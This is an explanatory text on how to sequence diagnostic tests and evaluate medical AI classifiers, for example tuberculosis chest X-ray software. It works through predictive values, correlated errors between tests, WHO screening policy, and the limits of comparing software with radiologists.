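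Suppose the example classifier triages for a confirmatory test with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity, and the two tests make their errors independently. In the group of 1,000 people with 10% prevalence, the classifier gives 635 negative results. The confirmatory test would be positive in only about 17 of those people, of whom 4 or 5 are ill. By checking which of these 17 are ill, researchers would learn how many more cases the clinic misses by not giving all 635 the confirmatory test. They would not find the ill people whom both tests miss, but the clinic was already missing them before it had the classifier.

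An add-on test can find extra cases among people who tested negative on the existing tests, or identify false positives among those who tested positive. The example classifier would be poorly suited to finding extra cases. If all 1,000 people had the 90%-sensitive test first, it would miss 10 of the 100 who are ill. Running the classifier on the 892 people with negative results would find 9 or 10 of the missed cases, but it would also flag about 265 healthy people, or 28 for every extra case.

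DermaSensor is best seen as an add-on test that might spare patients a referral, because doctors use it on lesions they already suspect. Its specificity is 20.7%, so it can prevent at most about a fifth of unnecessary referrals.

Studies also have to recruit the right patients for the test's role. Bossuyt and colleagues say that researchers should evaluate a triage test in patients at the start of the pathway, not in people who have already tested negative on the existing tests. They say an add-on test should be evaluated after the existing pathway. *Targeted test evaluation* adds a fourth role, for a test that creates a new pathway, such as screening for a disease that nobody currently screens for. Such a test has no existing test to be compared with, so the case for using it depends on whether the new programme does more good than harm.

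### Testing the positives again

If the clinic diagnoses the disease only when both tests are positive, the accuracy of the sequence is

sensitivity = Se₁ × Se₂

specificity = 1 − (1 − Sp₁) × (1 − Sp₂).

Se₁ and Sp₁ are the classifier's sensitivity and specificity. Se₂ and Sp₂ are those of the confirmatory test among people the classifier has flagged. A diagnosis requires both tests to be positive. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, call this the AND rule, or "believe the negative", because one negative result is enough to stop.

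With the example classifier and the confirmatory test above, the combined sensitivity is 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%, and the combined specificity is 1 − 0.30 × 0.02, or 99.4%. At 10% prevalence, 365 of the 1,000 people test positive on the classifier and take the confirmatory test. That test is positive in 85.5 of the 95 who are ill and 5.4 of the 270 who are not. The positive predictive value is therefore 94%, up from 26% for the classifier alone.

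The gain comes with more missed cases. The classifier misses 5 people and the confirmatory test misses another 9.5, so the sequence misses nearly three times as many as the classifier would alone. The AND rule can never be more sensitive than the less sensitive of its two tests. A clinic that acts only on the second result would be wrong to advertise the classifier's 95% sensitivity, because the sequence's sensitivity is 85.5%.

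The fairer comparison is often with giving everyone the confirmatory test, which would find 90 cases and wrongly diagnose 18 healthy people, a positive predictive value of 83%. Using the classifier first misses 4 or 5 of those cases but avoids 12 or 13 false diagnoses and 635 confirmatory tests. Reversing the order of the tests would leave the diagnoses unchanged, but all 1,000 people would have the more expensive test.

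A positive confirmatory result has a likelihood ratio of 0.90 / 0.02, or 45. The classifier's flag has already raised the odds of disease from 0.11 to 0.35, and multiplying by 45 gives odds of about 15.8, or the same 94% probability. Multiplying the two tests' likelihood ratios is correct only if the tests are conditionally independent, meaning that among people with the same true disease status, the result of one test doesn't help predict the result of the other.

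### When both tests make the same mistakes

Conditional independence often fails, because whatever caused the classifier's error can cause the same error in the confirmatory test. Suppose the confirmatory test wrongly flags 10% of the classifier's false positives instead of 2%. It then flags 27 of the 270 healthy people, the likelihood ratio of the second positive result drops from 45 to 9, and the positive predictive value falls from 94% to 76%.

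The table shows both cases at different prevalences, per 1,000 people.

| | Prevalence 1% | Prevalence 10% | Prevalence 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People sent for the confirmatory test | 307 | 365 | 625 |
| Ill people diagnosed | 8.6 | 85.5 | 427.5 |
| Healthy people diagnosed, if the test wrongly flags 2% | 5.9 | 5.4 | 3 |
| Positive predictive value | 59% | 94% | 99% |
| Healthy people diagnosed, if the test wrongly flags 10% | 29.7 | 27 | 15 |
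| Positive predictive value | 22% | 76% | 97% |

For example, old tuberculosis can leave scars on the lungs that look like active disease on an X-ray. Nguyen, Le-Quy and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection*, report that X-ray software may give falsely high scores to people who have had tuberculosis or have chronic lung disease. Scott (2025) notes that chest X-rays have low specificity where HIV and previous tuberculosis are common. Many of the people the software wrongly flags therefore have scarred lungs. If the second test is a radiologist looking at the same X-ray, the scars may mislead the radiologist too, and knowing that the software flagged the image could make this worse.

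A laboratory test for the bacterium's DNA uses different evidence from the software, so the two should share fewer errors. Their errors are still not fully independent, because a very sensitive DNA test can detect the remains of dead bacteria in someone who has been cured.

If the confirmatory test has 98% specificity in this population, correlation alone cannot explain a rate as high as 10%. The test would give only 18 false positives among the 900 healthy people. Even if all 18 were among the 270 the classifier flagged, the rate would be 6.7% and the positive predictive value about 83%. A rate of 10% means that the 98% figure came from a different mix of people, such as a study with few scarred lungs. Fanshawe and colleagues point out that the accuracy of each test limits how far their errors can overlap, and they recommend trying a range of values within those limits when data on the overlap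 are lacking.

In this example, the correlation between the two results among healthy people could not exceed about 0.22, but even a correlation of 0.1 would raise the number of false diagnoses from 5 to 11. Among ill people, overlapping errors help. If the confirmatory test would also have missed every case the classifier misses, the classifier causes no additional missed diagnoses, and the sensitivity of the sequence rises from 85.5% to 90%.

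Fanshawe and colleagues report real data on an extreme case, in which both tests are the same. The faecal immunochemical test (FIT) detects traces of blood in stool, a possible sign of bowel cancer. Oxford records included 1,309 patients with symptoms who had two FITs, and 10 of them had cancer. The first test was positive in 9 of those 10 and in 129 people without cancer, so 6.5% of positive results were correct. The second test was also positive in 8 of the 9 and in 63 of the 129.

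Requiring two positive results would thus raise the positive predictive value only to 11%. If the errors had been independent, only about 11 of the 129 people with false positives would have tested positive again, and the predictive value would have been around 40%. But a harmless source of bleeding, such as haemorrhoids, can cause a positive result both times. With only 10 cancers the exact percentages are uncertain, but 129 false positives are enough to show that false positives often recur when the test is repeated.

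Fanshawe and colleagues were more interested in the opposite rule, the OR rule, which counts a patient as positive if either test is positive and so should miss fewer cancers. If the two tests' errors had been independent, the rule would have raised sensitivity from 90% to 99%, but the second test did not find the one cancer that the first had missed. Specificity fell from 90% to 86%.

Rerunning the example classifier on a new image of the same patient would probably be similarly disappointing. *Addressing the need for economic modelling* suggests that researchers should report strong correlations between tests and discuss whether the clinic could drop one test.

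To address this problem, the World Health Organization (WHO) has recommended since 2019 that health workers diagnose HIV only after three consecutive reactive (positive) results on three different tests, starting with the most sensitive. WHO expects each test to have at least 99% sensitivity and 98% specificity. At those minimum values and 1% prevalence, a diagnosis would be correct only 33% of the time after one reactive result, 96% after two and 99.9% after three, if the tests' errors are independent. WHO therefore advises countries to check that the tests they combine do not give false positives on the same blood samples.

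### Chest X-ray software for adult tuberculosis

WHO's policy on tuberculosis software uses a classifier as the first of two tests. The software, usually called computer-aided detection (CAD), gives each chest X-ray an abnormality score, and the screening programme chooses the cut-off above which someone gets further testing. WHO (2021) allows programmes to use CAD in place of human readers for screening and triage in people aged 15 and over. The recommendation is conditional and based on low-certainty evidence.

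The software thus fills two of the roles Bossuyt and colleagues describe. It replaces the person who reads the X-ray, and it triages patients for the laboratory test that follows. Comparing it with human readers is the right way to evaluate it as a replacement, but that comparison cannot show that a positive result is strong enough evidence to start treatment, because the readers' positive results were not strong enough either.

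WHO's *Summary of the evidence and rationale* describes the comparison behind the recommendation, which drew on three independent evaluations of three products. In each, the evaluators set the software to the cut-off that caught 90% of laboratory-confirmed cases and compared its specificity with that of human readers. Results varied widely between settings for both software and readers, and the ranges overlapped so much that the expert panel saw little difference. The panel thought the comparison might understate the software's value, because many clinics rely on general practitioners who read X-rays less well than the readers in the studies.

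WHO considered screening and triage separately. In screening, health workers test people who have not sought care, and fewer than 5% typically have tuberculosis. In triage, patients have come to a clinic with symptoms or risk factors, and 10 to 20% typically have it. Disease found through screening tends to be at an earlier stage, so a cut-off that catches 90% of cases in triage may catch fewer in screening. Negative results also have different consequences, because someone who came to a clinic with a cough still needs an explanation for it, and WHO had no evidence that the software could detect other lung diseases.

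In June 2025, WHO announced that six software products for detecting TB had met its standards, after an independent assessment by the Foundation for Innovative New Diagnostics. In the announcement, reprinted in EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025), WHO says that people who screen positive should have confirmatory testing before they start treatment. It does not recommend the software for children under 15.

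WHO tells health workers to wait for a confirmatory test before treating adults whose X-rays the software flags, but its algorithms for children allow treatment after a weaker positive result. The difference makes sense because laboratory tests work much better in adults than in young children. When a good confirmatory test is available, treating on the X-ray alone would give many healthy people months of drugs for little gain.

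This policy works only if flagged people get the confirmatory test. If a fifth never do, the sensitivity of the example sequence drops from 85.5% to 68%. The problem is worse because healthy-looking people who attend screening often cannot produce sputum. WHO has since recommended tongue swabs for them, along with a new class of tests that smaller clinics can run themselves.

Capacity for confirmatory testing also influences where programmes set the cut-off. *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Min, 2026) describes a project in Tondo, Manila. The team started with a cut-off of 25 because it matched the on-site radiologists' referral rate of 35%. When referrals reached 37.5%, the team raised the cut-off to 28. Eight months later, the software was referring 32.6% of people, and 4.9% of everyone screened had a positive result on Xpert, the rapid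 DNA test. The team then raised the cut-off to 32. Referrals fell below 25%, and the share of people screened who were Xpert-positive fell to 4.2%.

For every 1,000 people screened, the last change saved at least 76 Xpert tests, and the project found 7 fewer cases. The higher cut-off may have missed those 7, or tuberculosis may have been less common among the people screened later. The project gave Xpert only to people above the cut-off, so it could not tell these explanations apart. Testing a sample of people just below the cut-off with Xpert would have helped.

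### Why a sensitive test may need a second screening step

Tuberculosis is so rare in a general population that sending every flagged person straight for a diagnostic test can work badly. WHO's *Target product profiles for tuberculosis screening tests* (August 2025) specifies for manufacturers how accurate new screening tests of all kinds, including software, need to be. About half of the laboratory-confirmed tuberculosis that community surveys find is in people who report no symptoms, so WHO wants tests that can screen large numbers of apparently healthy people.

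WHO's modellers wanted the whole sequence, from the first screening test to the diagnosis, to find at least 60% of people with tuberculosis. They also wanted at least 5% of the people referred for diagnostic testing to have the disease. WHO chose 5% because it represents the prevalence in groups where researchers have evaluated diagnostic tests. At lower prevalence, a test's published accuracy may not apply.

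The modelling led to three types of test. The table gives WHO's minimum accuracy for each and its estimates for 1,000 people, 10 of whom have tuberculosis (1% prevalence).

| Screening test | Minimum sensitivity / specificity | People referred for diagnostic testing | Ill people among them | People diagnosed | Ill people among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High sensitivity and high specificity | 90% / 80% | 200 | 9 | 12 | 8 |
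| High sensitivity, followed by another screening test | 90% / 60% | 125 | 7 | 9 | 6 |
| High specificity, moderate sensitivity | 60% / 98% | 25 | 6 | 6 | 5 |

The high-specificity test finds only half the cases, and WHO relaxed the 60% aim to include it. In the first row, about 4.5% of the people referred are ill, slightly below the 5% aim. A third of the people diagnosed in the first two rows do not have tuberculosis, even after a diagnostic test. At 0.1% prevalence, no test in the model could meet both aims, with or without another screening step.

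The example classifier is between the first two types. At 1% prevalence, it flags 307 people, of whom 3.1% are ill, so it falls short of the 5% aim. It would reach 5% only where prevalence was above about 1.6%, but WHO recommends community screening down to a prevalence of 0.5%. Because the confirmatory test has 98% specificity, it would still wrongly diagnose about 6 of the classifier's 297 false positives, compared with 8 or 9 correct diagnoses.

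A second screening test fixes this by removing most of the healthy people before they reach the diagnostic test. WHO used chest X-ray as its example, with 85% sensitivity and 70% specificity. Suppose the example classifier analyses something other than X-rays, such as the sound of a cough, and everyone it flags then has an X-ray. If the two tests' errors are independent, the number of people referred for the diagnostic test falls from 307 to 97, of whom 8.3% are ill. The final positive predictive value rises from 59% to 80%, but the sequence finds 7.3 of the 10 cases instead of 8.6.

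Whether the X-ray is worth losing that extra case per 1,000 depends on benefit and harm, as it does for any further test. If the confirmatory test's harm is 0.02 times H, as before, even a free X-ray does more good than harm only when the benefit of treating a sick person is less than about 6.5 times the harm of treating a healthy one. For tuberculosis the benefit could easily be larger than that, so a programme that could afford 307 diagnostic tests might do better to skip the X-ray and accept more false diagnoses. WHO's 5% aim doesn't account for this, because it comes from the groups in which researchers evaluated the diagnostic tests. The better argument for the X-ray is usually that the programme cannot afford so many diagnostic tests.

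The extra step could also help less if both tests wrongly flag the same people. WHO's figures for X-ray come from people already screened for symptoms, and nobody knows how well they would hold among the false positives of a test that does not exist yet. In WHO's two-step example, the first test flags about 400 people. If the X-ray then flagged half of the healthy people in that group instead of 30%, fewer than 4% of the people referred would be ill, below the 5% target.

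WHO also warns programmes not to use symptoms as the first of two screening steps. Someone with symptoms of tuberculosis should go straight to the diagnostic test, because their chance of disease is high enough to justify the test. Another screening step could only reduce the number of cases found.

### When confirmatory tests are scarce

High specificity can matter more than high sensitivity in a first test when confirmatory tests are scarce. In *Evaluation of Triage Tests When Existing Test Capacity Is Constrained*, Bouttell and Hawkins (2021) modelled clinics that could not give the confirmatory test to everyone who needed it. A triage test let these clinics assess more people and find more cases, and the gain was larger when the test had high specificity.

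Suppose a clinic can run 100 confirmatory tests a week, and prevalence is 10%. If it tests 100 people at random, it finds 9 cases. If it uses the example classifier first, it can screen about 274 people. The classifier flags 100 of them, including 26 who are ill, and the confirmatory test finds about 23 of those. With a classifier that has 60% sensitivity and 98% specificity, the clinic could screen nearly 1,300 people and find about 69 cases with the same 100 tests.

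That works only if 1,300 people are available. If only 274 come, the more specific classifier leads to about 15 diagnoses and the example classifier still leads to 23. A mobile team in a large town may run short of tests, while a clinic with a fixed list of patients is more likely to run short of people. WHO makes a similar case for its high-specificity test, which finds fewer cases per 1,000 people but could be worth having if it is cheap and simple enough to reach people whom no programme currently screens.

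### Software that changes only the order of reading

US regulation of radiology software distinguishes triage from diagnosis. The FDA created a category for triage and notification software in 2018, when it authorized a program that looks for signs of stroke on CT scans. Software in this category alerts a specialist to an urgent image. It does not mark suspicious areas on the image, and every image stays in the queue for its usual reading. Separate categories cover software that points out possible lesions, software that helps a clinician judge how suspicious a lesion is, and software that does both.

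Both kinds of error do less harm in triage than under a policy that clears negative results. Suppose 1,000 scans are waiting, 100 of them show the disease, and the example classifier moves the 365 it flags to the front. On average, the 100 scans that show the disease move from about 500th in the queue to 208th, but the 5 that the classifier misses move back to about 683rd. A radiologist will still read those 5, but the delay could seriously harm a patient with a stroke.

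Low specificity makes this kind of triage less useful because it moves more scans without disease to the front of the queue. If the classifier had DermaSensor's specificity of 20.7%, it would move about 809 of the 1,000 scans to the front, and the average scan with disease would be around 430th, not much better than without the software. This would not cause false diagnoses, but the urgent label would mean very little.

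## What a comparison with human experts can justify

People who want a classifier to make diagnoses on its own often compare it with doctors. They argue that clinics already accept an expert's reading of an image as a diagnosis, and that the classifier is as accurate as the experts, so refusing to accept its result as a diagnosis would be a double standard.

The argument also depends on a third, unstated premise that two readers with the same error rates are interchangeable. Each of the three premises can be true in one clinic and false in another.

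### What clinics do with an expert's reading

In *Prospective Multi-Site Validation of AI to Detect Tuberculosis and Chest X-Ray Abnormalities* (2024), Kazemzadeh, Kiraly and colleagues tested Google's tuberculosis software on adults at three health facilities in Lusaka, Zambia. The adults had symptoms, lived with someone who had tuberculosis, or had just been diagnosed with HIV. Each had a chest X-ray and gave sputum, which laboratories checked by culture and with a rapid DNA test. Ten radiologists in India read the same X-rays without knowing the laboratory results. Clinic staff did not see the software's results during the visit, so it did not affect anyone's care.

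Of the 1,827 people with a conclusive laboratory result, 192 (10.5%) had tuberculosis, almost the same prevalence as in the 1,000-person example. The researchers set two cut-offs in advance, one for high sensitivity and one to perform similarly to radiologists. The predictive values below follow from the reported error rates and the prevalence.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value | Negative predictive value |
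|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software, first cut-off | 87% | 70% | 25% | 98% |
| Software, second cut-off | 78% | 82% | 34% | 97% |
| Radiologists, average | 76% | 82% | 33% | 97% |

Only a third of the radiologists' positive readings were correct. A clinic that started treatment based on those readings would give months of drugs to about 294 people without tuberculosis to treat 146 with it. Tuberculosis programmes instead use the X-ray to decide who gets a laboratory test, so the first premise is false here. Software that matches the radiologists can replace them in triage, but matching them doesn't justify using it to confirm a diagnosis.

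Other specialties work similarly. A radiologist who finds a screening mammogram suspicious recalls the woman for more tests, and a dermatologist who suspects melanoma usually takes a biopsy. If a classifier performs as well as either of them, that shows it can choose who gets the next test.

The first premise is more plausible for an expert's full diagnosis than for a reading of one image. In the childhood tuberculosis data described earlier, clinicians diagnosed 672 children without laboratory confirmation, and those diagnoses counted. But the clinicians knew the children's symptoms as well as their X-rays, so a classifier that matches radiologists on X-rays alone has not matched these clinicians.

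The Zambian results also differed by HIV status. In people without HIV, the software had 90% sensitivity and 72% specificity at the first cut-off, while the radiologists averaged 83% on both. In people with HIV, the software had 82% sensitivity and 65% specificity at that cut-off, while the radiologists averaged 66% and 80%. People with both tuberculosis and HIV often have unusual or normal-looking X-rays, which are harder for any reader to interpret. In the group with HIV, about 23% of the software's positive results were correct, compared with about 29% of the radiologists'.

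Kazemzadeh and colleagues suggest that the software could be particularly useful for people with HIV. In this group, it missed about 13 of the 72 people who had tuberculosis, while the average radiologist missed 24 or 25. But it also flagged 35% of those without tuberculosis, compared with 20% for the radiologists. The radiologists could also have found more cases by flagging more people, so these figures alone do not show that the software is better at distinguishing people who have tuberculosis from those who don't.

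### Matching one error rate before comparing the other

In the whole Zambian group, the software at its first cut-off found about 21 more cases than the average radiologist and flagged about 196 more people without tuberculosis. Everyone flagged gets a laboratory test, so each extra case found requires roughly ten extra tests. A programme with plenty of tests might welcome this, but it would be accepting a different trade-off from the average radiologist's rather than getting the same accuracy.

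To compare skill, researchers have to hold one error rate equal and compare the other. When Kazemzadeh and colleagues set the software to the radiologists' average sensitivity, its specificity was 1.2 percentage points higher, and when they matched specificity instead, its sensitivity was 2.1 points higher. The software and the radiologists therefore had about the same skill on these X-rays, and the first cut-off simply allowed the software more false alarms.

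The study's claim that the software was "noninferior" to radiologists on both sensitivity and specificity holds only at the second cut-off. At the first, the software was more sensitive than the radiologists but did not meet the noninferiority criterion for specificity. A clinic that cites the claim but uses the first cut-off will get positive results that are correct 25% of the time instead of 33%.

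Radiologists' sensitivity is harder to adjust than software's. Kazemzadeh and colleagues told the radiologists to read for high sensitivity, but their average sensitivity was 76%, and none reached the 90% that WHO wants from a triage test. The most sensitive radiologist caught 84% of cases, with a specificity of 68%.

A noninferior classifier may also be somewhat worse than the experts, because noninferiority only rules out a deficit larger than a margin the researchers chose, which was 5 percentage points in Zambia. That margin is tolerable for triage. If the radiologists' specificity fell by 5 points, their positive predictive value would drop from 33% to 28%, and the laboratory would have more samples to test. The same margin could be far too large for a test that confirms disease. If the confirmatory test from the earlier example were given to everyone at 10% prevalence, lowering its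 specificity from 98% to 93% would reduce its positive predictive value from 83% to 59%.

The Zambian study at least tested the software and the radiologists on the same patients. Leeflang and Reitsma (2018), in *Systematic reviews and meta-analyses addressing comparative test accuracy questions*, explain that when two tests are evaluated in different groups, nobody can tell whether a difference comes from the tests or from the patients. Studies that compare tests directly are scarce. Of the 52 Cochrane reviews that set out to compare tests, only 22 included more than three such studies.

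A comparison that favors software over clinicians may still not justify letting the software diagnose on its own. *Image-based artificial intelligence for preoperative differentiation of pancreatic cancer from pancreatitis*, a 2026 meta-analysis, pooled eight studies in which software and clinicians assessed the same patients. Sensitivity was 88% for the software and 77% for the clinicians, and specificity was 88% and 80%. The size of the software's advantage is uncertain because the studies used different scans, algorithms and levels of clinical experience, and lacked statistical tests for paired results.

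Suppose the advantage is real, and half the patients have cancer. A positive result from the software would then be right 88% of the time, compared with 79% for the clinicians. If surgeons operated on every patient the software flagged, about one in eight of those patients would have only pancreatitis. Whether that is acceptable depends on how harmful the surgery is and whether a biopsy could settle the diagnosis first, and the comparison with clinicians doesn't measure either.

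### Average readers, the best readers and panels

"As accurate as experts" usually means as accurate as an average expert, and researchers often calculate that average in a way that favours the software. *Docs are ROCs* (Oakden-Rayner and Palmer, 2020) cites a review in which at least 70% of studies comparing software with people averaged the readers' sensitivities and specificities separately, or used figures derived from such averages. Equally skilled readers who differ in caution lie at different points on the same ROC curve. Because the curve bulges outwards, the average of those points lies below it and understates the readers' skill.

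For example, if one reader has 95% sensitivity and 70% specificity and another has 70% sensitivity and 95% specificity, their average sensitivity and average specificity are both 82.5%. If both readers judge the same evidence, and their scores follow bell curves of equal spread in ill and healthy people, an equally skilled reader with a threshold halfway between theirs would have about 86% for both measures. Software with 84% for both would therefore beat the "average expert" but be worse than either reader at telling ill people from healthy ones.

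Oakden-Rayner and Palmer avoided this by fitting a summary curve to all the readers in several well-known studies. In a comparison of skin cancer software with 22 dermatologists, the area under the curve was 0.94 for the software and 0.97 for the dermatologists, even though the point found by averaging the dermatologists' sensitivity and specificity separately fell inside the software's curve. In a pneumonia study with only four radiologists, the areas were 0.77 for the software and 0.73 for the radiologists, but the plausible range for the radiologists was 0.66 to 0.83. The original researchers had reported a significant advantage for the software.

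These reanalyses are approximate. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer mostly read the data off published graphs, and a summary curve extrapolates beyond the range in which the readers worked. Still, the Zambian study also reported separate averages for its radiologists, and the software's advantage in the matched comparisons was only 1 or 2 points, so a better averaging method could easily erase it.

Patients may also have access to a group of readers, which can be more accurate than an average reader. Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015), in *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, used 182 mammograms that 101 US radiologists had read independently. They formed random groups of radiologists and counted a patient as recalled if the share of votes for recall reached a set threshold. On average, a single radiologist had 76% sensitivity and 66% specificity. Groups of five could reach 86%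 sensitivity at about the same specificity, or 77% specificity at about the same sensitivity, and the groups also outperformed their own best member.

This worked because the radiologists made different mistakes, so the others often outvoted the one who was wrong. The gains levelled off at around nine readers. *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* reports that pooling doctors' diagnoses also improved accuracy in general medicine, and that larger groups did better.

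Few clinics can afford five readers per patient, but many European breast screening programmes use two and have them discuss any disagreement. Evidence that software equals one radiologist does not show that it can replace that system. In a clinic with a single reader, the relevant comparison is with that person. Berz (2026) points out in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* that a model that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform the doctor treating the patient.

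### When experts also define the truth

Laboratory sputum tests allowed the Zambian researchers to discover that radiologists missed a quarter of cases. In many studies, the reference standard is another expert's reading of the same image. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* covers 167 datasets used to evaluate eye software, and the reference labels usually came from human graders who looked at the same photographs as the software. One grader labelled the images in 17% of the datasets, two in 26% and three or more in 25%. The rest did not specify a number.

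A study of this kind measures how well the software agrees with experts, which can differ widely from how accurate it is. Suppose experts label 1,000 people, of whom 100 are ill, with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. They label 170 people as ill, and 80 of them are. Software that copied these labels exactly would score 100% for both sensitivity and specificity, although fewer than half of its positive results would be right. If the software instead made no mistakes, it would flag only the 100 people who are ill. Its sensitivity measured against the experts' labels would then be only 47%, because it would not flag the 90 healthy people whom the experts had wrongly labelled as ill.

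Experts disagree enough to affect what a comparison with them can justify. *Variability of Grading DR Screening Images among Non-Trained Retina Specialists* compared three retina specialists in Poland who graded photographs of 670 eyes for diabetic retinopathy. All three agreed on 385 eyes, or 57%. They agreed fully on only two of the 36 patients whose final grade was worse than mild. None of the specialists had special training in grading, and trained graders would probably agree more often.

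A safer approach is to use several independent graders and a senior doctor who settles disagreements. *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera*, a 2026 study from Liberia, did this with two optometrists and a retina specialist, none of whom knew the software's results. This removes many individual mistakes but not those that all the graders make because a photograph is poor.

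The comparison becomes circular if the software's output helps determine which answers count as correct. In *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, an evaluation in a national screening programme, researchers accepted the grade without further review for some images on which the software and the human grader agreed. If each misgraded 10% of images, and half of those errors were the same, they would agree on the wrong grade for 5% of images. Counting those grades as correct would halve the apparent error rate of both.

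Kazemzadeh and colleagues used both kinds of reference standard. They also tested a second program, which detects any abnormality on the X-ray, against the majority vote of three radiologists. It had 97% sensitivity, 79% specificity and an area under the curve of 0.97, compared with 0.87 for the tuberculosis software. Finding any abnormality may be easier than recognising tuberculosis, but part of the gap could come from the reference standard, since the second program was scored only on its agreement with radiologists who read the same X-rays.

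Expert labels are less of a problem when a disease is largely defined by its appearance. The severity of diabetic retinopathy depends on what is visible in the retina, so a careful examination by several experts comes close to the true severity. Whether a patient has cancer or tuberculosis depends on tissue or bacteria that the image may not show.

### What readers lose without the clinical history

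The radiologists in the Zambian study knew nothing about the patients except that they came from a screening centre in an area where tuberculosis is common. The software also had only the X-ray, so the comparison was even. But the study therefore did not measure how well the radiologists would have done in ordinary practice, where they can often read what is wrong with the patient on the X-ray request.

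Castillo, Steffens and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of clinical information on radiology reporting*, reviewed 20 studies, 16 of which examined accuracy, and concluded that clinical information improves accuracy. In one study, seven readers looked at 226 foot X-rays twice, and a drawing of where the foot hurt raised their sensitivity for fractures from 67% to 73%, while specificity rose from 93% to 94%. In another, eight readers assessed a mixture of X-rays with and without the patient's history, and the average area under the ROC curve was 0.84 with it and 0.75 without.

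Clinical history does not always help. A study of 247 chest X-rays, the kind of image that matters for tuberculosis, found no significant difference between reading with and without it. History can also mislead. When four readers were given ambiguous chest X-rays of children, they reported more signs of disease on normal images if the history suggested that the child was ill. The methods Castillo and colleagues describe vary too much to give a single figure for how much the Zambian radiologists lost by reading without a history.

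*New methods give better estimates of changes in diagnostic accuracy* warns that simple comparisons may make giving radiologists the patient's history look helpful even when it makes the final diagnosis less accurate. A radiologist who knows that a patient has a long cough and weight loss may call a faint shadow tuberculosis because of those symptoms. The treating doctor, who also knows about them, may then take the reading as independent evidence and count the symptoms twice. The better comparison is between the doctor's final diagnoses when the radiologist knew the history and when the radiologist did not, with the doctor using the history in both cases.

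To support the parity argument, researchers should therefore test the software as the clinic will use it. If the doctor will combine the software's score with the symptoms before deciding, researchers should compare that combination with a radiologist who also knows the symptoms. If the software's result will stand alone, they should compare it with a fully informed doctor, which is a much harder test.

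### When the classifier and the doctor make different mistakes

Two readers can have similar error rates and still miss disease in different patients. *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence* (Damar and Yaman, 2026) compared commercial software with one emergency physician on chest X-rays of 920 patients at a Turkish hospital. Each patient also had a CT scan within four hours, which served as the reference standard. The software and the physician independently checked each X-ray for eight findings, including a collapsed lung, a broken rib and fluid around the lungs.

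The researchers then calculated what would have happened under the OR rule, which accepts a finding if either of them reported it, and the AND rule, which accepts it only if both did.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 73% | 97% |
| Physician | 62% | 92.5% |
| Either (OR rule) | 90% | 90% |
| Both (AND rule) | 45% | 99.5% |

If the software and the physician had missed findings independently, the OR rule would have caught 1 − 0.27 × 0.38, or 89.7%, of them, almost exactly the observed figure. That is surprising for two readers of the same image, and much better than the result from the repeated stool tests. Their false alarms overlapped more than their misses did. Both raised false alarms on 28 findings, about twice as many as independent errors would produce.

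The hospital could not treat the software and the physician as interchangeable, even though the software was more accurate overall. Of the 1,232 findings on the CT scans, replacing the physician with the software would have gained 345 that the physician missed and lost 210 that only the physician reported. For 48% of collapsed lungs, only the software reported the finding. For 25% of cases of atelectasis, in which part of the lung fails to fill with air, only the physician did. Comparing only average accuracy hides these differences, which matter because some missed findings are far more dangerous than others.

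The two rules also suggest different uses for agreement and disagreement. Suppose the pooled error rates applied to a single disease with 10% prevalence. Per 1,000 people, the results would be:

| | People | Ill people among them | Probability of disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 49.5 | 45 | 91% |
| One positive, one negative | 130.5 | 45 | 34% |
| Both negative | 820 | 10 | 1.2% |

With the treatment and further test from the earlier example, the testing threshold is 1.5% and the test-treatment threshold is 75%. The doctor would then treat if the software and the doctor's own reading were both positive, order the further test if they disagreed, and stop if both were negative. This approach confirms the diagnosis in nearly half of the ill people without the further test. A learned rule could refine the approach by choosing between the software and the doctor in each case.

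A less specific classifier would help less. If the example classifier worked with this physician and their errors were independent, a positive result from both would mean a 74% probability of disease. That is well above the 26% after a positive result from the classifier alone and the 48% from the physician alone, but just below the 75% threshold, so the patient should have the further test.

Agreement on a negative result is not always safe either. The software and the physician both missed the same 22% of lung nodules and masses. At 10% prevalence, a person both had cleared would still have a 2.5% chance of having one, which is above the testing threshold.

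Several features of the study limit how far these figures apply to other settings. The figures describe individual findings, not whole patients, and come from people ill or injured enough to need a CT scan. The physician had no clinical history, and some findings on CT may not be visible on an X-ray. Damar and Yaman also simulated the rules from separate readings. A physician who sees the software's result first may change their own reading, and their errors would then overlap more with the software's.

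### Replies in favour of autonomy

One reply is that software is more consistent than people. *Image-based artificial intelligence for preoperative differentiation of pancreatic cancer from pancreatitis* gives this as a likely benefit, but still proposes the software as an aid to clinicians, not a replacement. In Zambia, the radiologists' sensitivity in people with HIV ranged from about 50% to 70%, so a patient's chance of detection depended partly on who read the X-ray. Software gives the same image the same score every time, and a clinic that has measured the software's predictive value can rely on that figure as long as its patients and equipment stay the same.

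But consistency also means making the same mistake every time. Wolf and colleagues could improve on single radiologists by adding more of them, whereas having the same software read the same image again adds nothing. One fault can also affect every patient. In the Zambian study, two of the sites shared an X-ray machine with a defect that put a faint grid pattern on its images. People can easily ignore such a pattern, but it may have reduced the software's accuracy, and the researchers couldn't determine whether it had. Even if software always gives the same image the same score, a patient's result can change between scans, as the poor agreement between repeat DermaSensor scans showed.

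The shortage of experts is a stronger reply. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* (Diaz-Perdomo, Losada-Peña and colleagues, 2026) cites that shortage and rising workloads as reasons for the interest in this software. Where no radiologist is available, the software does not need to match one. Leeflang and Reitsma argue that researchers should compare a test with its realistic alternatives, and in many clinics the alternative is asking about symptoms.

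The Zambian data allow a rough comparison of that kind. Counting everyone with at least three tuberculosis symptoms as positive would have caught 78% of cases, the same share as the software's second cut-off, but with a specificity of 43% rather than 82%. Most participants joined the study because they had symptoms, which makes symptoms look less useful than they would be in the general population. Even so, the software seems much better than symptoms at choosing which of these patients to test.

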